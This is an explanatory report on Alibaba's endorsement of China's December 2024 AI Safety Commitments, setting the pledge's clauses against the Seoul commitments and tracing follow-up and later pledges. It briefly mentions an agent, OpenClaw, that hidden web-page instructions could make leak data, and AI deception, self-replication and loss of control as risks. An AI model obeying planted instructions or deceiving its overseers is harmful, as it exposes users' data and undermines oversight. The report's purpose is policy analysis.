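# Alibaba and the Chinese AI Safety Commitments of December 2024

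## Who wrote the pledge and what Alibaba signed

On 24 December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, endorsed the AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺), a voluntary pledge of the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA). The signatories promise to set up teams responsible for AI safety, test their models before release, protect data, secure the software and hardware their systems run on, be open about what their models can and cannot do, and research the risks of the most advanced AI. The date comes from *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter by Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that studies and promotes AI safety. Concordia AI regarded the pledge as the strongest collective position Chinese industry had yet taken on AI safety, but noted that it has no binding enforcement.

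Alibaba is an e-commerce and cloud-computing group that also develops Qwen, a family of AI models that developers around the world download and build on. Alibaba's safety practices therefore affect many people who have never dealt with the company.

### The ministry behind the alliance

AIIA is formally an industry body, but it has close ties to the state. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees the think tank that drafted the pledge, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). CAICT also serves as AIIA's secretariat, and CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is AIIA's secretary-general (Wang Miao, 2025, *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*). This overlap probably explains why outside accounts differ on how the two are related. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes AIIA as part of CAICT, while Concordia AI describes them as two bodies that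 work closely together.

CAICT and AIIA had worked on AI safety before. In April 2024 they launched an "AI Safety Benchmark", a set of test questions on ethics, data security and content, according to Concordia AI's annual review, *AI Safety in China* (2025). Most of the benchmark dealt with content, though some questions tested whether a model showed hostility to humanity or would help with hazardous chemicals. Later that year the two bodies held workshops on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and on how attackers might use them. In reports of September and December 2024, CAICT discussed chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and loss of human control over AI.

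In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer (2025) gives two reasons why the pledge should count for something even though it has no penalties. The first is that industry initiatives in China usually follow government priorities closely, so MIIT's implicit backing gives the pledge a standing that a purely private promise would not have. The second is a precedent from 2019 and 2020, when AIIA working groups under CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up an Industry Self-Discipline Joint Pledge (行业自律公约). According to Singer, those recommendations became the foundation for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms, which choose what users see, and on deepfakes, which are fabricated but realistic images, audio or video.

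If that pattern holds, a company has a practical reason to take the pledge seriously, because it may later have to build what it could now build voluntarily. But the precedent is a single case, and Singer writes only that the alliance's backing "could foreshadow" policy. A signature may also be weak evidence of what a company intends to do, since staying off the list might look worse than signing when a ministry's think tank circulates the pledge and most of the large developers sign.

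MIIT could turn such promises into formal standards. On 27 December 2024, three days after the signing, it held the first meeting of an AI standardisation committee, as Jiemian's *China launches AI Standardization Committee* reported. The committee has a working group on safety and governance, and in March 2025 it published a draft plan for standards on subjects such as data security, infrastructure security and the safety of AI agents, as Concordia AI recorded. Several of these subjects also appear in the pledge, but this overlap is not evidence that MIIT set up the committee to carry the pledge out.

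### The seventeen companies

The text in China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) ends with the legal names of the first signatories, and some of these are hard to recognise. Beijing Volcano Engine belongs to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok; "Beijing DeepQuest" is DeepSeek, and Shanghai Xiyu is MiniMax. Under their familiar names, the seventeen are:

| Kind of company | Signatories |
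|---|---|
| Large technology firms | Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, ByteDance (through Volcano Engine), Huawei, Tencent, 360 |
| Model start-ups | 01.AI, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |
| Older AI firms | Fourth Paradigm, iFlytek, Megvii, SenseTime |
| Telecom operators | China Mobile, China Telecom (through its AI subsidiary) |

The first list includes most of the leading Chinese developers, but not Baichuan Intelligence or Moonshot AI, a start-up backed by Alibaba. The list is a poor guide to which companies were worried about advanced AI, because the chief executives of both missing companies had spoken about its dangers at a Beijing conference that June. According to Concordia AI, Baichuan's chief executive compared advanced AI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction, and Moonshot's raised the possibility of a model with intentions of its own.

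Ant Group, the financial-technology company that grew out of Alibaba's payments business, signed in its own name, so its safety work is not evidence of Alibaba's. That work includes an Ant executive's 2024 proposal for a "traffic light" system, with red lights for AI uses that violate human values.

### Which Alibaba signed

The signatory is "Alibaba (China) Co., Ltd.", a mainland company within the group. The listed parent is Alibaba Group Holding Limited, which is incorporated in the Cayman Islands, according to Alibaba's *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2026). Outside assessors may use a third name. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), part of the non-profit's comparison of AI developers, lists Alibaba Cloud, the group's cloud-computing business.

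Alibaba (China) and Alibaba Cloud belong to the same group, but the pledge has no clause on subsidiaries or sister companies. Its first commitment refers to safety governance "within the enterprise" without specifying which companies that includes. The natural reading is that Alibaba signed for all its AI work. If so, a grade for Alibaba Cloud is fair evidence about the signatory. Under a narrower reading, the pledge would cover very little, because the group could exempt almost any model by moving it to another of its companies.

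The label "Alibaba Cloud" is also out of date. Qwen came out of Tongyi Lab, Alibaba's laboratory for large models. The cloud business's technology chief, Zhou Jingren, still led the lab in March 2026, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Consolidates AI Efforts Into New Token Hub Unit* (2026), which describes the first of three reorganisations. That month Alibaba moved the lab and its other AI teams into a new business group, Alibaba Token Hub, run directly by Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, according to Reuters' *Alibaba CEO takes helm of new AI-focused business group* (2026). In April Wu made the lab its own business unit under Zhou, and Li Feifei became Alibaba Cloud's technology chief, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba restructures AI leadership, upgrades Tongyi Lab to business unit* (2026).

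The third change came on 8 June, when Alibaba merged Zhou's unit with another laboratory to form Token Foundry, which now builds the Qwen base models and reports to Wu. Zhou became the group's chief scientist and was given a new research institute to set up, according to Zimubang's *成立Token Foundry事业部，阿里大模型加速冲刺SOTA* (2026). Token Foundry sits inside Token Hub, which Alibaba counts as a core business alongside e-commerce and cloud services, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba Tightens AI Organization Further by Setting Up Token Foundry Unit*. Since the signing, responsibility for Qwen has moved away from the cloud business's technology chief, then changed again within three months. These changes matter because the pledge begins with a promise to designate a leader responsible for AI safety, and a person with authority over Qwen in 2024 may no longer have it.

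### Qwen

Many Qwen models are open-weight, meaning Alibaba publishes the trained parameters and anyone can download, run and modify them. Qwen 2.5 was the current generation when Alibaba signed. Singer judged it arguably world-class and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of benchmarks. *Alibaba has provided a governance path for AI* (Liu, 2024) reports that developers had already made more than 80,000 modified versions of Alibaba's models. Alibaba's *Responsible Technology, Sustainable Future* (2025) puts the number at over 100,000.

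Alibaba released its flagship model, Qwen4-Max, on 16 November 2026 with closed weights, unlike earlier Qwen flagships, according to Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses only some of them for each request. On DeepSWE, a coding test, it scored 75.7 against 74.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. On another test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 48.5, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 59.6 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 at 67.2. Independent evaluators also placed it behind the leading models, according to Ke Yang (2026), in *阿里巴巴发布新一代基座大模型Qwen4-Max*.

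Alibaba still releases the weights of its smaller models. The latest is Qwen4-35B-A3B, covered in TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), published on 4 December. It has 35 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active at a time, and developers can run it on their own machines. The Apache 2.0 licence lets them modify it and use it commercially. Qwen's standing among open-weight models in late 2026 therefore depends more on how widely people can use and adapt it than on Alibaba's most capable model, which they can no longer download.

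### What the law already required

Alibaba had to test its chatbots whether or not it signed the pledge. Interim measures that China adopted in July 2023 require developers to register chatbots and image generators for the public with the government. Concordia AI compares the procedure to licensing. The developer assesses the model's safety by running it against a bank of test questions. Cyberspace regulators then get access to the model before release and check its performance themselves, and both the provincial and the national authority must approve it. By the end of 2024, developers had registered 302 systems, 238 of them that year.

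The assessment is mainly about content. Its questions follow a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued in February 2024. That document mainly covers content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, and commercial violations, though it also mentions longer-term risks such as deception and self-replication by AI systems. A model can therefore go through a demanding official review that mostly covers what it says to users, and much less whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

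This makes compliance with the pledge harder to judge. If Alibaba reports that it tested a chatbot for harmful content before release, the test fits the pledge's second clause, but it is weak evidence that the pledge changed anything because the law required much the same thing. Better evidence would be work that registration does not require, such as published research on the risks of AI agents. Safety work on open-weight models could also be evidence, because registration applies to public services, while a developer who downloads Qwen can run a modified copy on a private machine without using any service Alibaba controls. The pledge mentions this problem briefly, with a promise of "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives".

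### What Alibaba said at the time

Alibaba does not appear to have published a statement about the pledge. Its vice president Qian Lei did discuss AI governance that same month at a seminar on large models, where he said that Alibaba had put security measures in place at every stage of a model's life, from research to use. Liu reported the remarks for the financial news site Wallstreetcn on 30 December 2024, but did not mention the pledge, which Alibaba had endorsed six days earlier.

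Qian described two layers of protection. Before launch, Alibaba builds safety into the model itself by screening and labeling its training data, adding safety material during training, and assessing its output on each category of risk. Once the model is in use, Alibaba applies external filters and checks daily whether the results meet its requirements. Alibaba also published a report on the development and governance of large models with the China Electronics Standardization Institute, the third year in a row that it had released research on AI governance.

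Much of this matches what the pledge asks for on testing and data, and also what a company would need to do to register a chatbot. The emphasis on risks in generated content suggests that the measures were meant for registration. In Liu's account, Qian did not say who at Alibaba was responsible for safety, what level of danger would stop a release, or what the company would do about models that other people had downloaded and altered.

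Alibaba Cloud addressed a more technical audience that month at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. In *Core Technical Interpretation and Best Practices of Responsible AI*, the abstract of a company talk, Lin and Zhang offered security detection and protection during data preparation, training, fine-tuning and use. In its sustainability report for the financial year of the signing, Alibaba Group wrote more generally that it would "uphold rigorous standards in technological ethics and safety". None of these statements is specific enough to check against the pledge, though a reader could take any of them as a sign of good faith.

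## What the six clauses require, compared with the Seoul commitments

The pledge is about a page long, with one paragraph for each of its six commitments. AIIA released it in Chinese and English, and AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the English as *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). Secrss (2025), a Chinese security news site, printed the July 2025 revision in both languages and is a good guide to the original Chinese wording. The English of the first five clauses barely changed in that revision, so the Chinese probably did not change much either.

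### The clauses in order

Clause 1 requires a signatory to name a leader responsible for AI safety and security, set up specialised teams to assess risks, manage those risks throughout development and deployment, and set out how it identifies and reduces them. The signatory must also define "realistic" risk baselines and adopt "appropriate" safety measures for open-source projects, two adjectives that leave most of the substance to the company. The text does not define a baseline or set any consequence for a model that fails one. The Chinese for "realistic" is closer to "fitting actual needs" (符合实际需求), which a company could reasonably take to mean the needs of its business.

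The Chinese text also ties the open-source measures to the moment of release (开源时). This timing suits Qwen because Alibaba cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. But CAICT, which drafted the pledge, conceded in its January 2026 report on AI safety governance that simple back-end safeguards are hard to apply to open-source models. An outsider can look for a named leader and a stated baseline, though clause 1 does not require a company to publish either.

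Under clause 2, specialists must red-team a model before each release or update by deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully. For large models, a signatory should give priority to testing general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Mistakes in those fields can hurt people, but a model could do well in all of them and still help someone grow a pathogen. The clause sets no pass mark and does not require the company to bring in outside testers or publish its results. Anyone can download an open-weight Qwen model and red-team it, but that would show only how safe the model is, not whether Alibaba tested it before release.

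Clause 3, on data, is more concrete. Signatories must detect and deal with data poisoning, in which an attacker plants corrupted material in the training data. They must also encrypt operational data, restrict access to business secrets and users' private information, and stop models from leaking either in their answers. The encryption requirement leaves less room for interpretation than almost any other in the pledge, but outsiders can rarely see whether a company meets it, and they usually learn of a failure only when data leaks.

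Clause 4 requires the company to monitor and protect the software and hardware on which AI systems run. The company must also carry out regular penetration tests (authorised attacks on its own systems) and have a plan for incidents that assigns responsibility and leads to improvements afterwards. The clause does not specify how often to test or to whom the company should report a weakness. Clauses 3 and 4 also do not mention the theft of model weights. This omission matters more now that Alibaba keeps the weights of its flagship model private.

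The transparency promise in clause 5 is the easiest to check, because anyone can read a model's documentation and see whether it includes the required warnings. Signatories must disclose their safety measures, give clear information about what a model can do, where it is suitable and where it falls short, and warn the public of potential risks in documentation or service agreements. It is harder to settle how much detail is enough, and a single sentence saying that the model may produce harmful content would arguably do. Clause 5 also gives outsiders some grounds to ask for the risk baseline in clause 1. A baseline is a safety measure, and signatories have promised to disclose those, so a company has no obvious excuse for keeping its baseline private.

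Clause 6 covers "frontier" research, which here mainly means research on new uses of AI. Companies must study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in applications such as agents and embodied intelligence (AI that operates robots and other machines), and share their findings with the public. This is the closest the pledge comes to addressing loss of human control, but it treats the problem as a research topic that has no bearing on whether a company may release a model. The clause does not mention deliberate misuse, which CAICT added in the July 2025 revision. Outsiders can count the published papers, but no wording requires a company to change a product because of what its researchers find.

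### One word for safety and security

English-speaking AI researchers often distinguish safety, which is about a system causing harm, from security, which is about protecting a system from attackers. The Chinese word 安全 (anquan) means both and is also used for national security, so translators have to choose each time. In the text that Secrss printed, 安全 becomes "security" in the clauses on data and infrastructure, "safety" where it appears next to reliability, and "security and safety" in the title. Clause 6 of the December 2024 English text counts bias and discrimination among "security risks", although they fit the meaning of "safety" better.

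The word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", which makes the pledge broader and easier to satisfy. Alibaba could test whether hackers can break into a model's servers, whether a chatbot produces politically forbidden content, or whether a model would help build a weapon, and truthfully call any of these 安全 testing. It could therefore run many such tests without testing for severe harm.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that China's approach to AI safety puts political content first. It cites standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025, which require developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 red-teaming questions and update it monthly. The standards list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", which were already a main subject of the registration tests. Ten of the pledge's seventeen signatories contributed to the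 standards, so China Media Project thinks the standards probably reflect what the pledge means by safety. It also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some and praised the government's work in the region, while the DeepSeek and Zhipu models named none.

The chatbot answers are evidence about Chinese content controls, but only indirectly about the pledge, which never mentions socialist values. A company that helped draft a content standard may mean something quite different when it promises to study AI agents. Still, the overlap between the companies that helped draft the standard and those that signed the pledge is a good reason not to assume that "red-teaming" in clause 2 means what OpenAI or Anthropic would mean by it.

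The official meaning of 安全 may also be widening. Sheehan (2024) found in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing, though it remained linked to geopolitical competition and technological progress. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which is non-binding official guidance, discusses open-source models and catastrophic risks in more depth than the first. A signatory could therefore interpret the pledge as covering severe risks, but the December 2024 text does not require it to.

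### What companies promised in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), applies only to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and its central promises form a procedure.

Under the Seoul commitments, a company assesses a model's risks before deployment and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, explains how it chose them, and gives examples of situations that would cross them. It then monitors how close its models are to those thresholds. If a model reaches one, the company follows a process it set in advance, and continues only if it judges that safeguards will keep the remaining risk below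 the threshold. It promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can do that.

Signatories had to publish all this in a safety framework by the February 2025 AI summit in France. They may withhold details that would increase the risk, or commercial secrets whose exposure would do more harm than good, but should still share more with trusted parties such as their home governments. They also promised to follow a list of current best practices, including internal and external red-teaming and protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders.

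The Seoul text also leaves companies plenty of discretion. It repeatedly uses the qualifier "as appropriate", lets each company set its own thresholds and change its approach if it publicly explains why, and includes no penalties. But it requires thresholds to be specific enough to tell whether a model has crossed them, and the Chinese pledge has no such requirement for a baseline.

| | AI Safety Commitments | Seoul commitments |
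|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | "Realistic" risk baselines, undefined | Thresholds for severe risks, with reasons and examples |
| Stopping | No promise | No development or deployment if risks cannot stay below the threshold |
| Testing | Red-teaming before release or update; no threats named | Internal and external red-teaming for "severe and novel threats" |
| Open-weight release | "Appropriate" safety measures | No separate rule; the same thresholds apply |
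| Data and infrastructure security | Detailed duties on poisoning, encryption, penetration tests and incidents | Mainly protection of unreleased weights |
| Publication | Safety measures, model limits and potential risks | A safety framework and how the company carries it out |
| Deadlines | None | Framework due by the February 2025 summit |

### A hypothetical Qwen release

Suppose Alibaba is about to publish the weights of a new Qwen model, and its testers find that someone with little training gets noticeably further on a dangerous biological task with the model than with a search engine.

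The Chinese pledge does not require Alibaba to run this test. Neither text mentions biology, but Seoul signatories promise to look for severe threats, while clause 2 of the Chinese pledge directs testers towards fields such as finance and law. Once Alibaba knows the result, clause 1 obliges it to follow its own procedure for handling risks and to take appropriate measures for an open release. Alibaba decides which measures to take, and could train the model to refuse such requests, retrain it without the relevant biological material, or keep the weights private.

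Refusal training would probably be the easiest option, but it is a weak safeguard for an open-weight model because people who download the weights can train the refusals away. Clause 5 would then require Alibaba to warn the public of the potential risk. Alibaba could therefore add refusals, publish the weights with a general warning about misuse, and claim to have met the commitments. A critic could fairly reply that a safeguard users can remove is not "appropriate", but the text names no one to decide this. The July 2025 revision would strengthen the critic's case because it adds a promise to prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios, but it still has no rule for stopping a release.

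If Alibaba had also signed the Seoul commitments, it should already have published its risk thresholds, and help with biological weapons would be an obvious risk to cover. Suppose its threshold is meaningful help to a novice. The test result would meet that threshold, and Alibaba would then have to assess the risk that remains after safeguards, given how people would use the model. Safeguards on downloadable weights would do little because users can remove them, so Alibaba would probably have to keep the weights private. It might still offer the model through its own servers, where it can filter requests and cut off users. If the risk still exceeded the threshold, Alibaba would have promised not to deploy the model at all.

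Alibaba could avoid this by setting a higher threshold, such as enough help for a novice to build a working weapon. The same test result would then permit the release. But biologists could read the threshold beforehand and object that it was too lax. Alibaba could also loosen its framework, as Western companies have. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The Seoul commitments therefore make a dangerous release harder to defend in public, but they don't prevent one.

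### Convergence, and its limits

Singer sees the two texts as evidence of convergence, and thinks their similar promises and sometimes identical language are good reasons to believe that Seoul directly inspired the Chinese pledge. The wording supports this. Seoul signatories promise to report a model's "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", while the Chinese pledge asks for its "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations", leaving out inappropriate use. Signatories to both also promise to use AI to address society's great problems. So many similarities are unlikely to be a coincidence in two short documents written seven months apart.

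Singer overstates how similar the two sets of commitments are on testing. He describes both sets of companies as promising red-teaming "to identify severe threats", but that purpose applies only to the Seoul commitments. Clause 2 of the Chinese pledge does not mention severe threats, and its stated aim is to improve models' performance, safety and reliability.

Singer does recognise the larger difference. He finds the Chinese pledge more thorough on data and infrastructure, and the Seoul commitments "fundamentally focused" on red lines. He suggests that Beijing wanted to show it was embracing AI after its crackdown on technology companies during the COVID years, and that red lines might have looked too restrictive. The preamble fits this explanation, since it presents safety as a support for "high-quality development", but it isn't evidence of why the drafters left out red lines. They may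 have found a list of good practices easier for seventeen companies to accept.

CAICT's later work suggests that any reluctance about red lines was limited or did not last. In its January 2026 report, CAICT advises developers to set criteria for how much frontier risk they will accept. It cites OpenAI's framework, which it describes as allowing deployment only of models rated at medium risk or below. Its example under "red lines" is Alibaba, which set compliance points on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. These are reasonable pre-release checks, but they are a different kind of red line from a limit on dangerous capabilities.

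Concordia AI, more cautiously, sees common ground on transparency and basic safety research, with Seoul placing greater emphasis on critical risk thresholds. This matches the texts better than Singer's account of testing does, but "emphasis" understates the difference, because Seoul signatories agree that a test result can stop a model and the Chinese pledge contains no equivalent promise. Neither Carnegie nor Concordia AI was a neutral observer of the Seoul process. The heads of both welcomed the commitments in the UK government's press release for the summit, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024).

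### The Chinese companies that signed in Seoul

If the Chinese pledge was a step towards the Seoul commitments, more Chinese companies should have gone on to sign them. Singer hoped they would do so at the Paris summit. On 28 January 2025 he correctly counted one Chinese signatory, Zhipu AI, which had joined at the original announcement on 21 May 2024. Ten days later, on 7 February, MiniMax and 01.AI joined, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic (MLex, 2025). This brought the Chinese total to three and the overall total to twenty. All three Chinese companies had also signed the AIIA pledge.

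Alibaba is not among the twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments. The Future of Life Institute, which collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, lists Alibaba Cloud as "Not Signed". *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, accounts for all the signatories and includes no Alibaba company under any name. The UK government's official page for the commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), records no additions after 7 February 2025.

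Alibaba has invested in companies that signed the Seoul commitments. MLex names it as a backer of MiniMax, and Alibaba companies as backers of Zhipu, but these investments do not bind Alibaba to the commitments. Singer reports that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, and he warns against reading their absence as a lack of interest. He does not say whether the organisers approached Alibaba.

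## How the pledge is followed up

The pledge does not name anyone to judge whether a company has kept it, so any follow-up has been left to CAICT. CAICT has asked the companies what they are doing and published summaries of their answers. In January 2026, it still described checking those answers as future work.

### The request for reports

CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025, less than three months after the signing. According to Concordia AI, CAICT wanted to know how companies had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used to evaluate safety, so that it could compile best practices for the industry. It also encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk, and referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Both are the kind of safety framework that Seoul signatories promised to publish.

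A company that followed the OpenAI or Anthropic examples would have to explain which dangerous capabilities it measures and what it does when a model has them, which is much more than the pledge asks. CAICT encouraged this part but did not require it. Concordia AI took the request as a sign that CAICT seriously intended to carry out the pledge. That seems right, though the request reveals little about the companies.

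### What the companies disclosed

In July 2025, CAICT and AIIA opened a public website with 43 practices, which CAICT says came from 18 companies. According to CAICT's January 2026 report, the practices cover all six commitments and include team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency plans.

The website also showed five new signatories, bringing the total to 22. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) names them as Honor, Vivo, Sangfor, Qi An-Xin and ZTE. Honor and Vivo are best known for phones, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin for cybersecurity, and ZTE for telecom equipment. The additions extended the pledge to other parts of the technology industry, but Moonshot and Baichuan, the two prominent model developers missing from the first list, were still absent.

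It is unclear whether Alibaba was one of the 18. CAICT's report and Concordia AI's account of the website both give the number without the names. If all 18 were signatories, at least 13 came from the original 17, because only five others had joined. Alibaba therefore probably took part, but this is only an inference from the numbers, which don't show what it disclosed.

Elsewhere, CAICT's report says that Alibaba, Tencent and others have set up organisations for AI safety governance, and it describes the compliance points that Alibaba applies to its products. Neither passage attributes any of the 43 practices to Alibaba. CAICT also thanks Alibaba (China), the company that signed the pledge, for its help with the report. Its description of Alibaba therefore records what the company and CAICT wanted to present, but is weak as independent evidence.

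CAICT presents the disclosures as practical action that advances AI safety governance, but Concordia AI called them "relatively generic" and found that they gave no detailed insight into what individual companies do.

Concordia AI's criticism matters more for judging Alibaba. The 18 companies reported 43 practices, an average of fewer than three each, for a pledge with six clauses. Some practices may be common to several companies. The average would then understate how much each one reported, but it would also be harder to tell which company does what. A short summary of common practice cannot show, for example, whether Alibaba's risk baseline has ever delayed a release.

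CAICT had asked for the material to compile best practices, and a pooled summary may be good enough for that. A smaller developer could learn from it how larger companies organise red-teaming. Companies may also have told CAICT more than it published. But it is a problem that CAICT also offers these summaries as evidence that signatories are keeping their word.

### The July 2025 revision

CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, released the Commitments Framework, a seven-clause revision of the pledge, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and another government-affiliated think tank joined him. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) hosted the session. It is a network of Chinese institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes.

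CnAISDA was five months old. Its founding members, which included CAICT, were universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks, with no companies. An official of China's main economic planning agency confirmed at the Shanghai session that CnAISDA had government support. But according to AI Frontiers, it has no dedicated staff or budget of its own, and its main purpose is to represent China in international discussions. Before the conference, the Carnegie Endowment had suggested that the government backed CnAISDA mainly for that purpose, and that concrete commitments in Shanghai would be an early test of its influence at home.

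The Framework goes only a modest way toward meeting that test. The main change to the existing clauses is in the sixth, which now includes a promise on misuse that covers "frontier fields" and high-risk scenarios. But the revision defines neither, and it drops the original's references to AI agents and embodied intelligence. Yu warned at the session that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the clause he released doesn't mention any of these.

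The new seventh clause is about international cooperation. Companies promise to take part in global discussions of AI safety and share what they have learned about identifying and reducing risks. They also promise public education and skills training, to help narrow the gap between those who benefit from AI and those who do not. Much of this could be useful, but a company could satisfy the clause by sending speakers to conferences and running training courses, without changing how it tests or releases a model.

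There is no good evidence that companies signed the Framework. Its opening presents it as an initiative of CnAISDA's members, and the text lists no company signatories. CAICT's January 2026 report counts 22 signatures on the December 2024 pledge and mentions the Framework separately, with no signatures. The five new names could easily be mistaken for signatories of the Framework because they appeared at about the same time as its text, and Concordia AI discusses them together.

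If critics said an open-weight Qwen release broke the new promise on misuse, Alibaba could reply that it signed the version without that promise.

### The argument over a "second round"

In their AI Frontiers article, Elmgren, Singer and Guest treated the Framework as a second, slightly stronger round of commitments. They noted that DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, had signed the December 2024 commitments but was "conspicuously absent" from the Framework.

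A reader called this highly misleading, arguing that the supposed second round was only AIIA's plan for future work, so no company had signed it yet. DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first set of promises.

The reader seems to be right about the signatures. If no company signed the Framework, the absence of DeepSeek's or Alibaba's signature isn't evidence about either company. But the Framework is written as a code of conduct, not just a work plan. It is in the first person, makes promises that apply at once, and invites public oversight. Alongside it, CAICT announced a plan for future work to get the promises carried out through disclosure, testing and verification. The reader may have confused the Framework with that plan.

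The companies had described what they were doing, but nobody had publicly checked, so the reader's other point, that they had already shown how they were implementing the pledge, is harder to accept. CAICT's own report supports this reading. It says the industry could in future use its voluntary commitments, trials in controlled environments and work with third parties to make sure that disclosures are true and that the measures work. It cites as a model a Singaporean pilot in which companies from several countries had their AI systems tested under a common framework, followed by a public report. It concedes that developers have not agreed on what to test or how. CAICT runs its own safety tests but has published the results without naming the models, so they can't be used to check a particular company.

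Outsiders also can't check much from what developers publish. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including Alibaba, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31 of them (3.6%), and just nine had results available by launch. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 releases.

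These figures do not measure compliance, because some of the models are older than the pledge, two of the nine developers never signed it, and clause 2 does not require anyone to publish test results. The companies may also have run tests privately. The total does not show Alibaba's own rate, which could be well above or below the average. Still, if developers rarely publish results, the public has to rely mostly on CAICT's summaries, which therefore need checking.

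### How other voluntary pledges have fared

Weak follow-up also occurs outside China. AI Frontiers described compliance with the Seoul commitments in 2025 as "patchy" and found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI also signed the AIIA pledge, so their record is a reason to doubt that signing the looser Chinese text changes much by itself. But the sample is small, and all three are start-ups with far fewer resources than Alibaba.

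The Seoul commitments have the advantage of requiring a particular document by a particular date, so anyone could see who had failed to produce it. The Chinese pledge has no such requirement. A signatory could have ignored CAICT's request for a report in March 2025 without breaking any of the six clauses, except perhaps the general promise of transparency.

American companies made an earlier set of promises to the White House in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on how well they had kept those promises. They identified a structural weakness in such pledges and concluded that companies should proactively disclose how they meet their public commitments, in a form others can verify. They also made recommendations on vague commitments and complicated AI supply chains.

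CAICT's website partly meets the first half of that standard. Having one body collect reports from many companies is arguably better than leaving researchers to search each company's publications. But the summaries do not meet the second half, because outsiders cannot trace most of their claims to evidence. The other two recommendations also apply to Alibaba, because clause 1 is vague and a long supply chain of developers builds on Qwen.

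A newer American pledge includes provisions for checking compliance. China National Radio (2026) reported that leaders of companies including Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia signed an agreement at the White House on 29 September 2026. They promised internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to run those controls and fix problems, an independent outside assessor, and oversight by an independent committee of the board. On paper, the outside assessor provides the check that CAICT left for later. Alibaba is not among the reported signatories. President Trump called the agreement morally binding, but it has no penalties and is too recent to have much of a record.

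### Later pledges in China

The sixth clause stopped mentioning agents in July 2025, but 13 Chinese companies signed separate commitments on agent safety in early February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. AIIA led those commitments. Concordia AI does not name the companies, so it is unclear whether Alibaba signed. Within weeks, Chinese authorities were warning about OpenClaw, an AI agent that had spread quickly in China, because attackers could use instructions hidden in web pages to make it leak data.

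At AIIA's plenary meeting on 3 February, Yu listed stronger industry self-discipline among the alliance's five priorities for 2026, and an MIIT official also called for it, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026). By then AIIA had 1,439 member organisations. Although many of them do not develop large models, 22 signatures is a small share of the membership.

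Several more documents followed that year, and only some of them are company pledges:

| Date in 2026 | Document | What it is | Alibaba's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | AIIA's agent safety commitments | Pledge by 13 companies | Not known |
| May | Ethics-Safety Guidelines for AI Applications 1.0 | Reference document from a standards committee | Helped draft it |
| July | Pact on personal data and AI agents | Pledge by internet companies | Among the first signatories |
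| July | Global initiative on AI agents | Proposal by China's internet regulator | Not a company pledge |
| July | World AI Cooperation Organization | Agreement between 29 countries | Not a company pledge |
| November | Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development | Pledge led by CAICT | Founding organisation |

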